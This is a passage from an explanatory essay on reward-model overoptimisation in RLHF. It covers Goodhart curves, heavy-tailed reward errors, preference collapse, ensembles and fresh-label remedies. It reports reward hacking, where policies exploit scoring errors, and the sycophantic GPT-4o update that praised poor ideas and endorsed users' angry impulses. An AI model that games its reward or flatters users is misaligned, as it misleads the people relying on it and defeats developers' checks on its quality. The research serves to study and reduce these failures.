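Comparing the policy with more recent versions of itself would reveal the problem. The policy at β = 3 beats the policy at β = 10 by 52% to 48%, and a policy that always says blue beats the β = 10 policy by about 60% to 40%. Up to about β = 2.7, a majority prefers the policy produced by each small increase in β to the one before, because the drop in green still matters more than the drop in blue. Beyond that point, each increase makes the policy slightly less popular than the one before.

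Another common way to optimise a score is best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With $n = 8$ in this example, it picks red 96% of the time and blue 4%. Best-of-$n$ depends only on the order of the scores, so red's narrow lead has the same effect as a wide one would.

A defender of the Borda count would say training is working, because red is the Borda winner. The example shows a failure only if the aim is to follow the majority.

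### What the overoptimisation curves measured

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of how optimisation can make a policy worse. Repeatedly asking people to judge a changing policy is expensive, so they replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the response it scored higher. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

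The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. To measure how far a policy had moved, the researchers used $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. They fitted a curve for each optimisation method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score. The constants $a$ and $b$, which differ between the two methods, describe the early improvement and the later decline. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve falls to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance.

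The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then accurately predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The decline was slower with larger proxy models and with proxies trained on more data, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same distance as a 1.2-billion-parameter one.

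These curves are good evidence that a policy can exploit the difference between two reward models, but they aren't evidence about majorities. The gold standard was a single score, so everyone in the simulated population had the same preferences. That ruled out majority cycles and any conflict between the Borda winner and the majority's choice. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people want.

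### What later work confirmed and revised

The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train the policy directly on comparisons. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for response length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. GPT-4 rated the responses, so this study also relied on a single model to measure quality.

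Gao and colleagues had found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

Their explanation treats the quality of each response as a random draw from a normal distribution. A policy that stays within a KL divergence of $K$ can't gain more than a multiple of $\sqrt{K}$, however good its information. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $2M$ normal draws is only about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above average. The allowed divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The developer misses possible improvements if the limit is smaller than this, and a larger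 limit risks letting the policy exploit errors in the score.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could reach on 128 new prompts. The square-root-of-log curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noise-free labels, and it also fitted well when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

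The curve's exact shape is less certain than the general pattern of diminishing returns. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as the square-root form (99.0% against 99.2%), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. If the square-root form is right and has no constant term, 500 times as much data would raise the best possible gain by only about 40%. Doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

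In the new study, Aouad and colleagues confirm that the best amount of optimisation depends on the data, but they still use a scalar gold model and leave tests with human preferences to future work. Even their noisy labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which rules out cycles. Their results therefore show how quickly estimation error shrinks, but would not reveal an aggregation error like the one in the colour example.

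### When a few extreme errors dominate

The damage from optimisation also depends on how often the reward model makes very large mistakes. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the error distribution.

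Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show why the usual KL penalty may not help if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. Suppose the base policy has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a response that the reward model overrates by more than 1,000 points. Raising that chance to 1% adds at least 10 points to the average score, with a KL divergence from the base policy of about 0.08. If responses overrated by more than a million points occur once in a trillion, raising their frequency to once in 100,000 also adds at least 10 points, but with a KL divergence of only about 0.00015.

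A policy can therefore reach an enormous average score despite the penalty, while almost always behaving like the base policy and giving users practically no benefit. But Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and there is no limit to how good a response can be, weakening the penalty improves the policy without limit.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of ordinary generated text looked roughly normally distributed, and a search for strings with extreme scores found none worth exploiting. Using the best string 1% of the time would have raised the average score by about 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13. This is reasonable evidence against catastrophic failure in those two models, although scores can look light-tailed when errors aren't. They also doubt that real errors are independent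 of quality, so the reassuring theorem may not apply.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a score a proxy if it is positively correlated with the true goal on the base policy's behaviour. They say reward hacking occurs if optimising that score makes the policy worse than the base policy by the true goal.

Suppose the goal in the colour example is to name blue. The fitted score has a correlation of 0.33 with that goal under the base policy, so it qualifies as a proxy. At β = 3 the policy names blue less often than the base policy, so the result counts as reward hacking. This happens even though every person voted honestly and the reward model had no estimation error.

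Laidlaw and colleagues recommend replacing the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)} - 1.$$

Because chi-squared divergence squares the new probability, it rises sharply when a very rare response becomes an occasional one. Both of the rare-error strategies above have a chi-squared divergence of about 100, but their KL divergences were 0.08 and 0.00015. Laidlaw and colleagues apply the chi-squared penalty to the whole distribution of situations and actions that a policy produces. They prove that it guarantees some improvement in the true goal, and that a proxy more strongly correlated with that goal needs a smaller penalty. In their tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and RLHF, penalising changes in this wider distribution prevented reward hacking better than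 the usual method.

The guarantee is of limited use for majority preferences. It can stop the policy from becoming worse than the base policy, but a policy that names blue 34% of the time would satisfy it. The majority would still prefer a policy that always names blue.

### When one answer crowds out the rest

Optimisation can also misrepresent people even when the scores are exactly right, as when the 60–40 split over the café answers became near-certainty at high β. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this near-total loss of minority preferences "preference collapse".

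A supporter of majority rule might accept this outcome. But the KL penalty can also work against the majority. Suppose the base policy gives the gentle answer, which 60% of people prefer, only 10% of the time. At β = 1, the trained policy gives it with probability

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.6}{0.1\times 0.6 + 0.9\times 0.4} = 0.14.$$

The gentle answer doesn't reach 50% until β is about 5.4. If the base policy never gave that answer, optimising under this penalty would never introduce it. Xiao, Li and colleagues prove that a family of related penalties has the same problem.

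One test of how uneven real base policies are used pairs of responses generated by Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small language models. The base model usually gave one response in a pair nearly all the probability, while the reward model was much more evenly divided between the two. One likely reason is that every extra word lowers the probability of an exact text, so longer responses are far less probable. This makes the result weaker evidence about the range of opinions a model expresses, because a particular long answer may be very unlikely even if the model often gives the same advice in other words.

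To fix this, they replace the KL penalty with a reward for variety, so that a response's probability is proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. With two responses, the policy then produces each in proportion to its predicted share of the vote. Applying this directly made OPT-1.3B write nonsense, because there are vastly more meaningless texts than meaningful ones. A revised version applies the new rule only to texts to which the base policy gives a reasonably high probability. By their measure, this reduced the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's by about 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

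Matching the reward model is useful only if the reward model represents people well. In the colour example, this rule would pick red 51% of the time, blue 38% and green 11%. It would sometimes pick green, although nobody ranks green first, and would still pick red more often than the majority's choice.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more flattering. It praised poor ideas and endorsed users' doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

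In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes several changes that had each looked helpful. One was an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

Automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to release the update because of the positive signals from users. The company later called this the wrong decision.

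This is a good example of a measure becoming less reliable once a model is trained on it. A thumbs-up may usually indicate a helpful answer, but flattery can get one too. The case is much weaker evidence that the score departed from majority preference. Users in the trial apparently preferred the update, so OpenAI may have correctly followed what most of them wanted at the time. The later complaints show that many people objected, but complaints aren't a representative sample of users' views either.

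The clearer divergence was between what people approved of in the moment and what was good for them. Someone may enjoy hearing that a risky business plan is brilliant and then lose their savings on it. Earlier evidence about annotators' biases makes such a conflict plausible, and a better rule for counting votes wouldn't resolve it. In its account, OpenAI also doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from that of the other changes.

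### Tuning models to a public leaderboard

Developers can also optimise a chatbot's score on LMArena's public voting site. Singh, Nan and colleagues report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the site let some companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period leading up to Llama 4's release.

Choosing the best of many noisy results is an example of regressional Goodhart. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest measured rating would on average be about two standard errors too high. The published rating would then overstate how often voters preferred that model, so the score would depart from the voters' own majority preferences until more votes after publication corrected it.

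When Singh and colleagues raised the share of training data that came from the site from zero to 70%, a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, didn't improve. A language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the higher win rate is only indirect evidence about human votes. LMArena disputed parts of the paper's analysis and defended private testing as a way to find the versions that people like.

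Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, and the version it released to the public later ranked much lower. Voters may well have preferred the experimental version's style, in which case the tuning gave most of them what they wanted. Whether it served other people depends on how closely the site's voters resemble them, and on whether a quick vote reflects what someone needs from a longer task. The gap in rank shows that developers can tune a model to these voters, but it doesn't show that most of them were misled.

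### What the remedies can fix

The simplest remedy is to optimise less. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like stopping training early, because it didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. They cautioned that this could depend on their training settings. Stopping early can avoid the decline caused by estimation error if the developer has an independent way to detect the peak.

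Stopping early reduces aggregation error less. In the colour example, even the best β gives blue only 38% of the time, less often than red. Maura-Rivero and colleagues add that a policy held near its starting point is a compromise with a pretrained model that nobody has aligned with people's preferences. Weak optimisation preserves whatever that model tends to produce, as the gentle café answer showed.

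Another approach is to train several reward models and use their average score, or a cautious score that falls when they disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which such ensembles limited overoptimisation. One of these, *Helping or Herding?* (2023), by Eisenstein and colleagues, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Ensembles work best when each model makes different mistakes. Reward models built from the same base model may share its biases, which averaging won't remove.

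An ensemble of reward models does not correct a pure aggregation error. If ten models learned the exact vote shares in the colour example, all ten would give red the same 0.31-point lead over blue, and their agreement would look like a reason to trust the result.

Periodically collecting fresh labels on the current policy's responses, and refitting the reward model to them, is more promising. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages with a new reward model at each stage, the final gold score rises by

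$$b\,d\log k.$$

This assumes that the constants stay the same and the distances can be added together, and Gao and colleagues didn't test it. In their model, new labels reduce the errors that appear when the policy produces outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on, but not the regressional error, because each new reward model has its own noise.

New labels can also correct an aggregation error, because they change which responses people compare. At β = 0.9 in the colour example, the policy names green only 12% of the time. If the developer samples new pairs from this policy and refits the score to those pairs alone, blue scores about 0.16 higher than red. Starting from this policy and optimising against the new score, again with β = 10, produces a policy that names blue 79% of the time. The five people's preferences are the same, but green now appears in too few comparisons to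 put red ahead.

The correction works only if the developer discards the old comparisons or gives them little weight. If the developer pools old and new data and green still makes up more than a fifth of the responses compared, red keeps its lead. Developers who reuse published preference datasets get no correction.

When majority preferences form a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A), training on fresh labels can move the model around that cycle, as self-play can. Fresh labels also repeat any bias that most annotators share, such as a liking for flattery.
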